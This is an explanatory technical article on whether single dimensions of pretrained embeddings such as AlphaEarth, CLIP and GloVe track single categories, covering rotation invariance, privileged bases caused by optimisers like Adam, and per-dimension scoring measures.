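# Exclusive and shared dimensions in pretrained embeddings: how to tell whether one dimension tracks one category

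## What would it mean for one dimension to belong to one category?

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a square of ground in a satellite image. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists. A pretrained model is one that a developer has already trained, usually on a very large, general dataset, and that other people then apply to their own tasks.

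Most users never alter the model. They compute or download the embeddings, label a sample of them, and fit a small classifier that predicts a category from the numbers. Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, presented satellite embeddings for this use, and their 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land are the main real case for asking what single dimensions mean. Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, used the numbers to separate cultivated from uncultivated land in Maine. They could not have retrained the model, because Google has released only its output. Logistic regression, which learns one weight for each of the 64 numbers plus a constant, correctly labelled 93.5% of pixels on patches of land held out from fitting. A random forest of 200 decision trees managed 93.75%, and labelling everything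 uncultivated would have scored about 82%. Logistic regression did nearly as well as the forest because the embedding already mostly separated the two categories.

A dimension is one position in the list, for instance the ninth number of the 64. A direction is a line through the space of all possible lists, and an input's place along it is a weighted sum of the dimensions,

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ,

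where the e's are the input's numbers and the w's are fixed weights. A dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Logistic regression finds a direction, so its success shows that the embedding holds the category somewhere, possibly spread over every dimension at once. Google advises users of the AlphaEarth data to keep all 64 numbers together, since they are "not independently interpretable". Even a direction can mislead. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with one unit for each pairing of a colour and a shape. A classifier could find "red" there by adding up the red units, though no unit stands for red.

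Researchers nevertheless name single dimensions, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does with human labels. *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?* (Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues, 2026) recommends selecting single dimensions for mapping. People also rely on a dimension's label when they use it to monitor a model or delete the dimension to remove a concept. If the label is wrong, the monitor flags the wrong thing or the deletion damages something else.

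### A toy embedding

An invented example with four categories and four dimensions illustrates the possibilities. Dimension d1 is 1 for animals and 0 otherwise, d2 is nearly a copy of d1, d3 is 1 for large things, and d4 is 1 only for lorries.

| Category | d1 (animal) | d2 (near copy of d1) | d3 (large) | d4 (lorry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
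| lorry | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The direction d3 − d1 has a value of 1 for lorries, 0 for horses and bicycles, and −1 for cats. It therefore picks out lorries as well as d4 does, although neither d3 nor d1 is specific to lorries.

### Three meanings of "exclusive"

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal in which each neuron in an image classifier fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Applied to categories, this ideal conflates three claims about a dimension. The dimension may carry information about only one category, it may be necessary to the embedding for only one category, or its removal may harm only one category.

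Judging by information, d4 is the only candidate, since d1, d2 and d3 each separate two categories from the other two. It does carry a little information about cats: if the four categories are equally common, learning that d4 is 0 raises the chance of a cat from one in four to one in three. But d4 is still exclusive to lorries, because it separates them from the rest and has the same value for cats, horses and bicycles.

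Whether the embedding needs a dimension depends on what the other dimensions hold. Researchers use a strict version of this idea to choose inputs, or features, for classifiers. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011), following Kohavi, defines a feature as strongly relevant if removing it alone always makes the best possible classifier less accurate. A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some smaller set of features still improves accuracy. By this standard, the embedding does not need d4, because d3 − d1 finds the lorries without it. It also does not need both d1 and d2, because either can replace the other. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) points out that a rule that kept only strongly relevant features would discard both members of such a pair. Here, that would leave cats and bicycles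 with identical numbers.

This kind of redundancy is common. The Madelon dataset, from a 2003 feature-selection contest, describes points in a five-dimensional space by their five coordinates and fifteen combinations of them. All twenty features are relevant, but none is strongly relevant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that Takeshita and colleagues (2025) could delete up to half of the dimensions of text embeddings at random with only minor damage to retrieval and classification.

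In the toy embedding, only d3 has no substitute. Without it, cats and horses have the same numbers. Under the strict standard, such a loss always affects at least two categories, because if some cats become indistinguishable from members of another category, those members also become indistinguishable from cats. A dimension can be necessary for exactly one category only under a looser standard, such as a drop in accuracy beyond a chosen threshold, and then the result depends on how common the categories are. In a sample of 1,000 horses and ten cats, the best guess for any animal without d3 is "horse", which gets every cat wrong and every horse right. An analyst who looked at accuracy by category would conclude that d3 was necessary only for cats.

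The harm from removing a dimension depends on the classifier in use at the time. Suppose the analyst has written a fixed rule. If d4 is 1, the answer is lorry. Otherwise, if d1 is 0, the answer is bicycle. Any remaining input is a horse if d3 is 1 and a cat if d3 is 0. The analyst now sets one dimension at a time to 0 without changing the rule. With d4 at 0, lorries are classified as bicycles and nothing else changes. With d3 at 0, horses are classified as cats, while cats are still classified correctly, as are lorries, because their d4 is still 1. With d1 at 0, all cats and horses are classified as bicycles. Setting d2 to 0 changes nothing, because the rule does not use d2.

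| Dimension | Categories with the high value | Categories that no classifier can fully separate without it | Categories that the fixed rule gets wrong when it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | cat, horse | none | cat, horse |
| d2 | cat, horse | none | none |
| d3 | horse, lorry | cat, horse | horse |
| d4 | lorry | none | lorry |

A removal test would therefore label d3 the "horse dimension", although its value is just as high for lorries. It would label d4 the "lorry dimension", which is correct in terms of the information d4 carries, although the other dimensions are enough to identify lorries. If the analyst had instead defined lorries as large things that are not animals, removing d4 would have had no effect, and removing d3 would have made both horses and lorries harder to identify. Trained networks show a similar mismatch between what a unit responds to and what its removal affects.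 *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment in which removing units that responded selectively to one class reduced accuracy on particular classes, but not always on the class the units responded to.

A dimension can also carry no information about a label by itself and still be needed to predict it. Suppose a dealer sells cats and lorries but not horses or bicycles, and an analyst wants to predict "for sale". With equal numbers of each, half of the animals and half of the vehicles are for sale, so d1 alone doesn't help. The same is true of large and small things, so d3 alone doesn't help either. Together, d1 and d3 determine the label exactly. This is called synergistic information. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from redundant information, which two sources both carry, and unique information, which only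 one of them carries. A test that scores dimensions one at a time would give d3 a zero for this label, even though the analyst needs d3 to tell the cats from the horses.

### Related and unrelated categories

Whether a dimension is exclusive or shared depends on the labels as well as on the embedding. Cats and horses share d1 because both are animals. If the labels were "animal" and "vehicle" instead, d1 would be exclusive to animals.

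*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) calls a feature monosemantic if it responds to one concept that a human can name and stays near zero otherwise, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. By this definition, d1 is both shared and monosemantic, with "animal" as its concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two distinct concepts and whose activity, when changed, affects the model's behaviour on both. It gives superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions, as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons.

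"Unrelated" is a human judgement, and d3 shows how it can go wrong. Horses and lorries seem unrelated until someone thinks of size. An analyst whose list of concepts left out size would wrongly call d3 polysemantic.

A truly arbitrary pairing can perform just as well on the original task. Suppose we replace d3 with a dimension that is 1 for cats and lorries and 0 for horses and bicycles. Together with d1, it still gives each of the four categories its own pattern, so a suitable classifier makes no more errors than before. The difference appears with new inputs. A model that has learned "large" will probably give an elephant an informative 1, but "cat or lorry" gives no basis for choosing an elephant's value. Benson and colleagues give a conceptual example from mapping, in which one dimension encodes both water and trees. A model that estimates the height of the forest canopy, and was trained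 only on forest, may then appear confident over a lake. Water and tree pixels lie close together in that dimension, so a check for unfamiliar inputs that relies on distance can miss the error.

### Why sharing is to be expected

Counting the dimensions needed gives a reason to expect categories to share them. Giving each of K categories its own dimension takes K dimensions, or K − 1 if one category is represented by all zeros. But n dimensions that are each either on or off have 2ⁿ possible patterns, so giving each category its own pattern takes only log₂ K dimensions, rounded up. Sixteen categories need four dimensions, and a thousand need ten.

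In the toy embedding, d1 and d3 alone distinguish all four categories: a horse is 1 and 1, a cat 1 and 0, a lorry 0 and 1, and a bicycle 0 and 0. Each dimension is 1 for half of the categories. This is true of any binary code that uses every available pattern, so no dimension in such a code is exclusive to one category when there are more than two categories.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, which have one unit for each item, from distributed ones, in which each unit stands for a set of items. The active units in a distributed representation identify an item as the intersection of their sets, as "animal" and "large" identify a horse. The paper recommends assigning a unit to a set instead of a single item, provided that membership of the set implies something about membership of other sets. "Large" meets this condition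 better than "cat or lorry" does. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, also argues for distributed representations, by comparing how many parameters each approach needs. A method such as clustering, which assigns each input to one of N groups, needs parameters in proportion to N, whereas a distributed representation can distinguish exponentially many regions with the same number of parameters, because each parameter serves many inputs that are not near neighbours.

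Sharing can also help represent continuous quantities. Hinton and colleagues considered units that each cover a zone in a space of k properties, such as position, orientation and size, so that the active units locate a feature where their zones overlap. The accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of a zone. For a feature with six properties, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, even though each unit becomes less specific. The advantage disappears when many features are close together, because each zone then contains several of them and the active units no longer determine which features are present.

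The count sets a minimum, but there are reasons for a model to use more dimensions. In Olah's example, four on/off units can represent sixteen coloured shapes if each shape gets an arbitrary pattern, but then a linear classifier cannot in general pick out everything red or everything square. A code with separate units for colours and for shapes needs more units but makes those groups easy to pick out. Items that share a unit in this code are related, unlike those that share one in the four-unit code.

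The count also doesn't prove that any particular dimension is shared. AlphaEarth has 64 dimensions, and the land-cover map that Benavides-Martínez and colleagues used has eleven classes, so there is room for several exclusive dimensions per class. But K in the argument is the number of distinctions the model has to represent, which is far larger than eleven because its training also covered radar, surface temperature, elevation and climate records.

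## Why should a single coordinate mean anything at all?

The toy embedding was built with one dimension for size and another for lorries, but the dimensions of a trained model may not have such clear meanings. The model represents each input as coordinates along a set of axes, and a different set of axes would often describe the same inputs equally well. An analyst therefore has to ask whether the dimensions differ at all from other directions in the same space before asking whether any of them is exclusive or shared.

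### The rotation argument

An orthogonal matrix Q is a square table of numbers whose rows have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Multiplying every embedding by the same Q turns the whole cloud of points around the origin, possibly with a mirror reflection, but never stretches it. In symbols, QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. For any two embeddings x and y, it follows that

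(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y.

The dot product x·y multiplies two lists position by position and adds the results. The rotation Q leaves dot products unchanged, so it also preserves lengths, angles and distances, which can all be computed from them (|x − y|² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y, for example). A linear classifier that scores an input by w·x gives the rotated input the same score if its weights are changed to Qw.

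Rotating d3 and d4 of the toy embedding by 45 degrees replaces them with d3′ = (d3 + d4)/√2 and d4′ = (d4 − d3)/√2, while d1 and d2 stay the same.

| Category | d3 (large) | d4 (lorry) | d3′ | d4′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorry | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The dimension that marked only lorries now marks only horses, although no distance has changed. Horses and lorries used to differ by 1 in d4 and not at all in d3. Now they differ by 0.71 in both, so the distance between them is still √(0.71² + 0.71²), or about 1. A classifier can still find the lorries, because (d3′ + d4′)/√2 equals the old d4.

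An analyst who received only the rotated numbers would report a horse dimension and no lorry dimension. A linear classifier's accuracy would not show which version was the original. If nothing in training distinguishes the two versions, the result depends on the network's random starting values, and a second training run may produce the other version.

The label "lorry" is still correct for d4 in the original coordinates, and anyone who uses that release can rely on it. But the match may be due to an arbitrary choice of axes, in which case it isn't evidence of how the model organises its inputs.

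Some common tools depend on the axes. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so a random forest may perform differently after a rotation. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread, as Mughees and colleagues did before fitting their logistic regression, also treats the coordinates separately. But their simplest classifier assigns each pixel to the category whose average direction is closest in angle. It labelled 90.2% of pixels correctly, and no rotation of the 64 numbers would change that figure.

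### What can single out the axes

Researchers call a basis, or set of axes, privileged when something in the network or its training makes those axes differ from other directions. Any operation that acts on each coordinate separately can make a basis privileged.

One such operation is the ReLU, which many networks apply to each number in a layer to replace negative values with 0. It doesn't change the original d3 and d4, because they are never negative. In the rotated version, it changes the horse's d4′ from −0.71 to 0, which shrinks the gap between horses and lorries in these two dimensions from 1 to 0.71. A network with a ReLU at this point would therefore give different results with the two sets of axes.

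Penalties added during training can have a similar effect. A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute values distinguishes the axes, whereas a penalty on the sum of squares does not, because rotation preserves length. For one horse and one lorry, d3 and d4 add up to 3, while d3′ and d4′ add up to 2.83 once the minus sign is ignored. The sparsity penalty is therefore slightly lower for the rotated version, so a privileged axis need not be the one a human would choose to label. Requiring all values to be non-negative would rule out the rotated version unless the sign of d4′ were flipped.

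Under some conditions, sparsity determines the axes almost completely. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* for Varimax, a method that looks for the rotation in which each input has a few large values and many near zero. If the underlying factors are independent and take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, there is only one best rotation, apart from reordering the axes and flipping their signs.

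The optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also favour particular axes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the error changes with each weight. If the coordinates rotate, the gradient and the step rotate with them. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of that coordinate's past gradients. On the first step, this reduces every slope to its sign. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), Adam's step has the direction (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.78, −0.64), so the step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The two steps point 45 degrees apart, though the network and its error are the same.

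Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed more generally that if an update rule just applies one fixed function to each entry of the gradient, it can work the same way under every rotation of the axes only if that function is linear. Singh also trained copies of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Plain gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of weight matrices that determine the heads' attention scores differed by 56%. This shows that the outcome depends on the axes, but not that Adam aligns categories with them.

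Rounding also acts on each coordinate separately. If a computer stores each number to limited precision, keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates may help, and some researchers suspected that this shaped the axes of language models.

### Rotation as a control

The rotation argument shows that an axis may be arbitrary. Whether it is arbitrary in a given embedding is a matter for measurement, and the measurement is simple:

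1. Compute the result of interest on the original dimensions, such as the number of dimensions that a stated test finds exclusive.
2. Draw a random rotation Q. A standard way is to fill a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then make its rows perpendicular and of length 1.
3. Multiply every embedding by the same Q and repeat the whole analysis, including any fitting of classifiers and any choice of thresholds.
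4. Do this for many random rotations and see where the original result falls among them.

If the original dimensions do no better than the rotated ones, the result reflects how the points are distributed and would hold for any axes. If they do clearly better, the original axes are privileged for that test. If the original axes were arbitrary, they would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all of 99 rotations.

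The 45-degree angle in the toy embedding was hand-picked. At 20 degrees, horses have the values 0.94 and −0.34 and lorries have 1.28 and 0.60, so neither new dimension singles out one category. Nearly every random angle gives a similar mixture, so the control would correctly show that the original axes are special.

The rotation must be the same for every input. Zhao and colleagues instead rotated each input independently, which destroyed the structure of the cloud. They applied this procedure to CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. Embeddings of ordinary photographs had strongly preferred directions compared with the scrambled data, while embeddings of pure noise images did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on their two measures). Their test can detect that an embedding has some natural set of axes, but not whether those axes are the model's output coordinates.

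### From random directions to partly privileged axes

An early comparison found nothing special about the original axes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. The images that most strongly activated a single unit looked related, for example digits with the same kind of stroke, but the images that scored highest along a random direction looked just as related. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its units. They also cited earlier work that found word embeddings to be stable only up to a rotation. But they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, so they could not tell whether a unit also responded moderately to many other things.

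*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the visual judgement with a count. It used images labelled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, it compared the regions where the unit's activity was in its top 0.5% with the regions labelled with each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either region. A unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and each layer was measured by the number of different concepts its units detected.

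The researchers counted the concepts detected by 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle. The rotated layer could still support exactly the same classifications, because the next layer can undo the rotation. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

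This is strong evidence that AlexNet's axes were privileged, plausibly because AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit. It is weaker evidence about exclusivity, because Bau and colleagues gave each unit only its top-ranked concept, even if the unit detected several. The random axes still produced a fifth as many detected concepts as the original axes, so finding a dimension that matches a concept does not by itself show that the axes are privileged.

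Each layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the axes of this stream were not arbitrary in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions sometimes took extreme values. With arbitrary axes, a feature would typically contribute only about 3% of its size to each dimension. The result was unexpected because the matrices that layers use to read from and write to the stream could absorb any rotation of it.

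The main measure was kurtosis, calculated across the coordinates of each vector. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. Arbitrary axes should give about 3, because the coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause of the extreme values, the researchers removed the axis-dependent part of the model's normalisation step, but the values remained. They then rotated the finished model, and its error barely changed, which was evidence against rounding as the cause. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values appeared along the axes used inside the layers rather than those of the stream.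 Adam was therefore the most likely remaining cause.

*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, whose updates don't favor any coordinate axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that a version of Adam that computes its averages in rotated coordinates effectively eliminated the extreme values.

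Adam's dependence on the axes also helps it train networks. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam trained networks less well after a random rotation of their weights, and worst when the rotation mixed all the weights together. The effect was smaller for ResNets, a family of image networks, than for transformers.

A dimension may have extreme values without meaning anything. *S2D* (2026) reviews this evidence and describes the extreme sizes as mostly by-products of optimisation that the network does not need. Caples and Neuhaus reported only early signs that interpretable features align with the extreme dimensions, and they did not settle how Adam would cause this.

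De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) addressed the question of meaning more directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, comparing 12 language models with other models, human brain activity and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone. For each unit in another model, they found the single best-correlated axis using one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons.

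Correlations with brain activity also fell under rotation, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, as did matches with linguistic features. The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did clearly better than the original axes. They call the original axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random ones but not the best available. They also cite work by Khosla and colleagues from the same year, which found privileged axes in networks for vision and hearing.

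These correlations are averages over many units, so they are weak evidence about any particular one. They do show that a unit can respond to several things and still be more informative than a random mixture of units. The gap of 0.02 also suggests that a random axis would provide most of the information about another model that a single coordinate axis in these models provides.

### AlphaEarth's axes

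How far this applies to AlphaEarth depends on how Google trained it. The embeddings have unit length, which any rotation preserves. Most of the training procedure Brown and colleagues describe also treats all directions alike.

During training, the model replaces its embedding with a randomly chosen nearby direction before passing it to the networks that reconstruct satellite images and other measurements. This limits how much detail the embedding can convey. The random directions follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density at x is proportional to exp(κ u·x), where u is the embedding and κ sets how tightly the directions cluster around it. With κ fixed at 8,000 in 64 dimensions, the noise tilts the embedding by about five degrees. The density depends on x only through its dot product with u, so the noise is the same on every side of the embedding. It therefore does not distinguish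 the coordinate axes from other directions, whereas learning a separate noise level for each coordinate would.

The decoders have two hidden layers of 512 units each. In a standard network of this kind, the first layer computes weighted sums of the embedding's 64 numbers before applying any nonlinearity. If the embedding were rotated, different weights could produce the same sums, so the decoders don't favor any axis. A ReLU at the end of the encoder would favor the existing axes, but Mughees and colleagues found values from about −0.51 to 0.48, and a ReLU can't output negative values. The reconstruction error is calculated from the measurements, not from the embedding's coordinates.

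Three more terms in the training objective compare embeddings with one another or with text. One rewards the model for producing similar embeddings when some of the input images are missing, and another matches places with descriptions of them. Both use dot products. The third, called batch uniformity, spreads the embeddings over the sphere by pushing the absolute dot product between embeddings of different inputs towards 0. The target is 0 because random directions in many dimensions are close to perpendicular.

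The printed formula for batch uniformity is ambiguous. It sums |uᵢ·u′ᵢ| for i from 1 to 64, which is the number of dimensions, whereas a training batch contained 256 image sequences. If i stood for a coordinate, the loss would depend strongly on the axes. For example, the perpendicular vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would score 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees to (1, 0) and (0, −1) would reduce the score to 0. Such a loss would directly favour exclusive dimensions, because it would reward the model for using different dimensions for different inputs. The paper's wording supports the other reading, since it describes the absolute value of a dot product between two embeddings, which rotation does not change. Only the training code could confirm which reading is correct.

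The clearest reason to expect some preference for the axes is the Adam optimizer, which Brown and colleagues used for all 100,000 training steps. If Adam produced extreme dimensions like those in language models, a few bands should dominate the variation in the data. In Maine, Mughees and colleagues found that the three most variable bands together held about 11% of the variance, while an even split would give any three bands 4.7%. The three directions with the most variance, each a mixture of all 64 bands, held about 57%. Dominant bands are therefore unlikely, at least in Maine, but a dimension can track a category without varying more than the others.

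Before release, Google takes the square root of each coordinate's size, keeps the sign, and rounds the result to fit in 8 bits. This rounding treats the coordinates separately, but it happens after training, so it cannot have shaped what they represent. It also has little effect, moving a typical coordinate of about 0.125 in size by at most about 0.003, which is less than the training noise of about 0.011 per coordinate.

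The design therefore gives little reason to expect single bands to be meaningful, which fits Google's warning against interpreting them one by one. Google suggests comparing years by the dot product or angle between whole embeddings. The warning is guidance, not a test result, and nothing else in the published design conflicts with the possibility that Adam created a preference for single bands.

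If the axes are largely accidental, labels for bands may also stop applying when Google retrains the model. The released data already come from version 2.1, while the paper evaluated version 2.0. The listed changes are to training data, loss weights and image artefacts, and none of them would keep the axes the same between versions.

Changing the axes does not necessarily produce cleaner dimensions. Benson and colleagues found that AlphaEarth's principal components, the directions of greatest variance, are also polysemantic. Principal components are one rotation, chosen for variance, so they cannot replace a comparison with many random rotations. That comparison requires only the released embeddings and a set of labels, not access to the model.

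## How is one dimension's contribution to one category measured?

Once an analyst has a set of axes, they usually give each dimension a contribution score for each category, which measures how much the dimension helps distinguish that category from the rest. For 64 dimensions and eleven categories, this produces a table of 704 scores.

Some scores compare the dimension's values inside and outside the category and ignore all other dimensions. Others measure how much a trained classifier relies on the dimension, which depends on the other dimensions available to it. The two kinds of score can disagree. In the toy embedding, d4 by itself picks out every lorry, but a classifier that uses d3 − d1 gives d4 no weight.

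### Scores from the dimension alone

The simplest comparison uses averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a class selectivity index from neuroscience:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the dimension's average for the category with the highest average, and μ_rest is its average over all the other categories. The index is 0 if every category has the same average and 1 if only one category has an average above 0. In the toy embedding, d4 scores 1 and d1 scores (1 − ⅓)/(1 + ⅓), or 0.5. d2 separates the categories exactly as d1 does but scores only 0.42, because its low value is 0.1 instead of 0. Negative values are a bigger problem because they can push the index above 1. For example, averages of 0.2 and −0.1 give an index of 3. The formula therefore does not suit AlphaEarth's embeddings, which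 have both positive and negative values.

A unit can also have a high index without fully separating one category from everything else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet. In one late layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, but no unit had higher values for every image in a category than for every image outside it. A likely reason for the high scores is that many units are at 0 for most images. Their average outside the category is then tiny, so even a modest average within it gives an index near 1.

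The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses ranks instead of averages. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the category has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Folded AUROC is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so it is also high when members consistently have lower values than non-members.

A cat's d1 value equals a horse's and exceeds a bicycle's and a lorry's, so if the four categories are equally common, the AUROC for cats is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.833. For bicycles it is (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or 0.167, which folds to 0.833. All four categories therefore get the same folded score from d1. The folded score for d4 is 1.0 for lorries and 0.667 for each of the other categories. A cat's d4 value, for example, equals a horse's and a bicycle's and is lower than a lorry's, which gives 0.333 before folding.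 The folded score is above 0.5 because d4 gives a little information about whether an item is a cat.

This leftover score shrinks as the number of categories grows. With K equally common categories, a dimension that marks exactly one of them gives each of the others a folded AUROC of

0.5 + 0.5/(K − 1).

For eleven categories, that is 0.55.

AUROC does not account for how common the category is, which matters when using the dimension as a detector. One AlexNet unit in the comparison by Gale and colleagues responded to Monarch butterflies. The share of Monarch images above the best threshold exceeded the share of other images above it by 0.82, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.82. But only 1,241 of about 720,000 images showed Monarchs, so roughly 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. At a higher threshold, 59 of the 60 images above it showed Monarchs, but the other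 95% of Monarch images fell below it.

AUROC can also miss a category whose members cluster in the middle of a dimension's range. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, found such a case in GloVe embeddings, which represent each word by 300 numbers learned from English Wikipedia. In dimension 133, words about cars had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with −0.04 and 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. If both groups follow normal distributions, the folded AUROC is only about 0.54, even though an extreme value is good evidence that a word is not about cars.

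The researchers therefore used the Bhattacharyya distance between two normal distributions:

¼ ln[¼(σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2)] + ¼(μₚ − μ_q)²/(σₚ² + σ_q²).

The category has mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, and the rest of the vocabulary has mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q. The first term of the distance measures the difference in spread, and the second measures the difference in means. For the car words, these terms are about 0.161 and 0.003. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

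Şenel and colleagues calculated it for all 300 dimensions and 110 categories containing 6,559 different words. Dimension 2 mainly tracked the sciences. Dimension 45 tracked housing, rooms and the sciences, and dimension 6 tracked many categories weakly. They identified these patterns from plots, without a fixed cut-off. Dimensions 2 and 45 both tracked the sciences, so a category may depend on other dimensions even if one dimension is exclusive to it.

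Clear cases like dimension 2 seem to have been unusual. For each dimension, the researchers also checked how many of each category's words were among the highest or lowest, and kept the result for the best category. By this measure, GloVe did little better than random vectors. With 110 categories to choose from, some category will match almost any dimension fairly well by chance. This comparison did not test GloVe's particular axes, which a comparison with randomly rotated GloVe vectors would have done.

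Scores for different categories may not be comparable. In their results, the metals category had the largest total distance because it contained few, closely related words, while the pirate category had the smallest because its words were loosely connected. The researchers rescaled each category's distances to add up to 1 before using them as weights.

Another score, η² (eta squared), considers all the categories at once. It is the share of a dimension's variance that lies between categories:

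η² = Σ n_c(μ_c − μ)² / Σ(x − μ)².

The first sum runs over categories, where category c has n_c members and average μ_c, and the second runs over all inputs. An η² of 1 means that inputs in the same category have the same value. This is true of every dimension in the toy embedding, so d1 and d4 both score 1. η² shows whether a dimension follows the categories, but not how many of them it singles out. The separate terms of the first sum help distinguish the two dimensions, since lorries account for 75% of that sum for d4, whereas each category accounts for 25% for d1.

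| Dimension | Selectivity index | Folded AUROC | η² | Largest category's share of η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.50 | 0.833 for every category | 1 | 25% |
| d2 | 0.42 | 0.833 for every category | 1 | 25% |
| d3 | 0.50 | 0.833 for every category | 1 | 25% |
| d4 | 1.00 | 1.0 for lorries, 0.667 for the others | 1 | 75% |

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used η² on a large scale. The researchers showed 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and calculated the similarity between each model's embeddings of every pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's similarities with 50 non-negative dimensions, 8,100 in total, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models.

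Dimensions that reappeared more often had higher η², with a rank correlation of 0.63. About 78% of the variance was between categories in the most widely recurring tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least recurring tenth. Even 29% is well above the 8% expected by chance, which is not zero because averages of only 12 photographs differ even when the values are random. People who looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions found no common theme in 78% of the least recurring dimensions, compared with 4% of the most recurring.

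This is good evidence that different models organise photographs by similar concepts. Rotating an embedding would not change the similarities, so they are not evidence about the models' original coordinates. A high η² also doesn't make a dimension exclusive, because a dimension for "animal" could score close to 1 while covering hundreds of the 1,854 categories.

### Scores from a trained classifier

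A one-versus-rest classifier separates one category from all the others pooled together, and its scores measure what a dimension adds when used alongside the other dimensions. The most direct score is the dimension's weight in a logistic regression. Weights depend on units (doubling a dimension's values halves the weight required for the same effect), so analysts usually rescale all dimensions to the same spread first.

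Near copies cause a harder problem. In the toy embedding, d2 equals 0.1 + 0.8 × d1, so a classifier that needs one unit of "animal" can put a weight of 1 on d1, 1.25 on d2, or 0.5 on d1 and 0.625 on d2, and make the same predictions once the constant is adjusted. A common penalty on the sum of squared weights spreads the weight over both dimensions. More copies would make each weight smaller, although the information would be just as important.

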